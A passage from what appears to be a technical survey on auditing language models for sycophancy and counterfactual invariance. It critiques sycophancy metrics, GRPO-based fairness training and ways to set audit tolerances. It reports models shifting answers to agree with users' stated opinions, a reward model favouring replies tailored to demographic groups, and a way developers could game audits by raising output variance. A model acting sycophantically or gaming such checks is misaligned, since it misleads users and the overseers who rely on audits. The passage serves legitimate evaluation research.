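S = log₁₀( (share of A answers when the user favours A + τ) / (share of A answers when the user opposes A + τ) )

Here τ is a constant, one millionth, that prevents division by zero, not a tolerance. The shares cover 500 questions, each answered once with a single token at temperature zero. The score therefore compares two distributions of answers pooled across questions, not the answer distributions for each question.

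Six models answered questions about moral conflicts, the quality of written answers and public debates. On the moral conflicts, average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (a ratio of about 1.3) to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3 (a ratio of about 3.3). Scores generally rose as the user expressed more certainty, and commands had the strongest and most consistent effect.

A ratio of shares can be misleading. With 500 questions, the smallest nonzero share is 0.002, which limits the score to about 2.7 when both shares are above zero. The highest reported score, 5.97, is possible only if the second share was exactly zero, so the size of τ largely determines it. One more A answer would have reduced it to about 2.7. The score also depends on the choice of reference answer. If the opinion moves the share of "yes" from 0.80 to 0.90, the score is 0.05 with "yes" as the reference and 0.30 with "no".

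Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on about 42,600 factual questions with known answers. They stated a correct or an incorrect opinion in 21 ways. Each model gave one short answer with greedy decoding. The table shows averages across models and topics.

| Answer without an opinion | Opinion added | Answer with the opinion | Frequency |
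|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | incorrect | 19.5% |
| correct | correct | incorrect | 4.5% |
| incorrect | correct | correct | 52.8% |
| incorrect | incorrect | correct | 9.6% |

The changes in the second and fourth rows can't be simple agreement with the user, because the new answer contradicts the stated opinion. These rows indicate how often an added sentence changes an answer for other reasons, but they aren't a proper baseline. A correct opinion probably helps a model keep a correct answer, so a neutral sentence might change more than 4.5% of correct answers.

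The framing with the largest effect was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was incorrect, this framing lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Attributing the opinion to an expert had the next largest effect, a drop of 16 points. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the "we" version may change the task. A model could reasonably interpret it as a request to repeat the group's view, in which case a changed answer isn't a failure of invariance.

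*SyPS* measures how much sycophancy varies across eight versions of the same situation. Each of nine open models gave one reply per version, and a rule or a language-model judge labelled each reply as sycophantic or not. The score for a situation is the share of the 28 pairs of versions whose labels differ. Requests for reassurance and expressions of distress often increased sycophancy, while a request for an independent judgement tended to reduce it.

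Like any comparison of single draws, this score can be well above zero when the user's framing has no effect. Its maximum is 0.57, reached when four labels are sycophantic and four are not. Errors by the judge can also inflate the score. The judge agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time on the open-ended questions. If the remaining 13.6% were independent errors, a model whose true label never changed would score about 0.23.

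*BASIL* uses probabilities that the model states in its output. The model estimates how likely an outcome is given some evidence, first with no opinion, then with a third party's prediction, and then with the user's. Suppose it gives 67% without an opinion, 72% when a third party predicts the outcome, and 85% when the user does. The 13-point difference between the last two estimates is the extra shift that comes from the user being the source. The third-party version is a baseline, much like a paraphrase, but it controls for the information in an opinion rather than the change in wording.

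A second measure in *BASIL* checks whether the model's stated probabilities are consistent with Bayes' rule. If the model puts the outcome at 50% before the evidence, and the evidence at 80% likely with the outcome and 40% without it, the updated probability should be

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%

A stated 85% is therefore 18 points above the correct 67%. The study reports sycophantic shifts across several models. Most models that already over-reacted to evidence made significantly larger errors when the user expressed an opinion. But the probability a model states for an outcome is different from how often it predicts that outcome. A model that states 67% might predict the outcome in every sampled reply.

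| Work | Result for each prompt | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Bhalla and Gligorić | one answer at temperature zero | shares of answers, pooled over questions |
| Seo and colleagues | one greedy answer | correctness with and without an opinion |
| *SyPS* | one labelled reply | labels across eight versions |
| *BASIL* | a probability stated by the model | stated probabilities across three versions |

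These measures can help an auditor find framings to test with repeated sampling. They cannot show that a particular pair is within a tolerance, because they do not estimate the answer distribution for each prompt.

### Training for invariance

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, tried to train a model to treat paired prompts alike. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on conversations that didn't mention people, then used reinforcement learning on pairs of prompts that differed only in race or gender and should have received equivalent replies. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, drew 16 replies to each prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on human preferences, and made the higher-scoring replies more likely.

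Ordinary GRPO made the replies more helpful but less invariant, partly because of the reward model. It scored the same reply about 0.24 higher, on average, when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. GRPO compares only replies to the same prompt, so a constant difference cancels. But replies also scored higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. This difference doesn't cancel, so it rewards the model for tailoring its replies to the person's group.

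Demir and colleagues tested four ways to counter this:

- *Response Matching* penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between next-token distributions under the two prompts.
- *Reward Symmetrization* scores each reply under both prompts, after swapping words such as "he" and "she", and averages the scores.
- *Reward Expectation Matching* penalises a difference between the average scores of replies to the two prompts.
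- *Transformed Reward Expectation Matching* does the same, but swaps the words in one set of replies so that it can score both sets under the same prompt.

Response Matching is closest to the distance bounds described earlier. It did well on benchmarks with fixed choices, but not on open-ended replies. The two replies often began alike and then diverged, with short demographic phrases inserted into one. Language-model judges scored the transformed version highest on open-ended replies, but it matches only averages. If every reply to one prompt scores 5, while half the replies to the other score 2 and half score 8, the averages are equal but the distributions are very different.

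All four methods kept the model more invariant than ordinary GRPO did, but the gap still grew with each of them. None restored the invariance of the starting model, which Demir and colleagues describe as invariant and unhelpful. For the open-ended results, each judge scored one reply at a time without seeing the reply to the paired prompt, so those results don't measure a distance.

### Three sources for a tolerance

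One option is to compare replies to the altered prompt with repeated samples from the original. Yang and colleagues did this for MedPerturb, with ten replies per prompt at temperature 0.7. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed a larger difference than sampling noise could explain, but 12 of those 14 didn't exceed the baseline set by paraphrasing.

Resampling is useful for measuring noise, but it doesn't provide a tolerance. Two batches of replies to the same prompt come from the same distribution, so the true distance between them is zero, and the observed distance shrinks towards zero as the auditor draws more replies. Using that observed distance as the tolerance is therefore, in practice, another test for equality.

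A paraphrase baseline provides a limit that doesn't shrink with the sample size. If harmless rewordings move the answer distribution by 0.04 on average, an auditor can require that a stated opinion move it by no more than 0.04 plus a small margin. Before passing the model, the auditor should check that the upper confidence limit on the excess over the baseline is below the margin, rather than rely on a nonsignificant result.

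The choice of paraphrases still affects the limit. A language model usually writes them, and in a medical description a small rewording can change the emphasis or make the patient seem less reliable. Yang and colleagues point out that these changes in meaning inflate the baseline and make real effects harder to detect.

The third option is to base the tolerance on the harm a change would cause. If N people receive an answer, an increase of Δ in the probability of a harmful answer causes about N × Δ additional harmful answers. Suppose 200,000 patients a year ask whether they need to see a doctor, and a hospital will accept at most 100 additional missed referrals. The tolerance for that answer is then 100/200,000 = 0.0005. For advice about a four-day week, where a changed answer would probably do less harm, 0.05 may be strict enough.

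A tolerance based on harm can depend on which answer changes and in which direction. An unnecessary appointment usually does less harm than a missed emergency, so the hospital could allow a larger change towards referral than away from it. This approach requires estimates of how many people ask and how much harm each error does, and both may be uncertain. Some people will also object to unequal treatment by race or gender however few patients it harms, and a count of additional cases doesn't reflect that objection.

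The resulting tolerance may also be too small to check. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating a change to within 0.0005 at 99% confidence takes about 21 million replies per prompt. For short replies, the check may be feasible with access to the logits. Otherwise, the auditor has to report the smallest change the audit could rule out and let the hospital decide whether that is small enough.

### When the baseline is itself too high

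The main objection to a paraphrase baseline is that a model that is unstable everywhere can still pass, as in the MedQA results. The table adds an illustrative limit of 10% on the share of answers that may change.

| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Changed by swapping gender | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| Significantly more than paraphrase? | no | yes |
| Within a fixed limit of 10%? | no | yes |

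The smaller model does better when judged by the baseline alone, although a gender swap changes its answers twice as often. The same can happen with resampling. On the MedPerturb question about managing at home, swapping gender produced an average divergence of about 0.02 in both Llama models, but the test flagged only the larger model because its answers to a repeated prompt varied less. A developer could therefore turn a failure into a pass by making a model's answers to a repeated prompt vary more.

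The baseline helps show whether the attribute itself causes the changes in output. Yang and colleagues present their framework as a test of whether a model is *especially* sensitive to an attribute, and they don't claim that a model that passes is reliable. If paraphrases change 14.1% of diagnoses, the model has a serious problem that training on gender-swapped questions alone would probably not solve.

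This reply is convincing only if the auditor also tests the paraphrases against a fixed limit. A question and its paraphrase are a prompt pair too, so the same tolerance τ can apply to both comparisons:

D(original, gender swapped) ≤ τ and D(original, paraphrase) ≤ τ

The smaller MedQA model would fail both requirements if τ were a 10% limit on changed answers. How far its rate of changed answers exceeds the rate under paraphrase would help the developer decide what to fix, but it wouldn't determine whether the model passes.

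A model can treat two groups differently even when changing the group flips its advice no more often than a paraphrase does. Suppose a paraphrase changes the advice for 140 of 1,000 male patients, with 70 losing a referral and 70 gaining one. Describing the same patients as women also changes the advice for 140, but all of them lose a referral. Comparing flip rates would show no gender effect, even though the women receive 140 fewer referrals. A limit on the average signed change would detect this difference.
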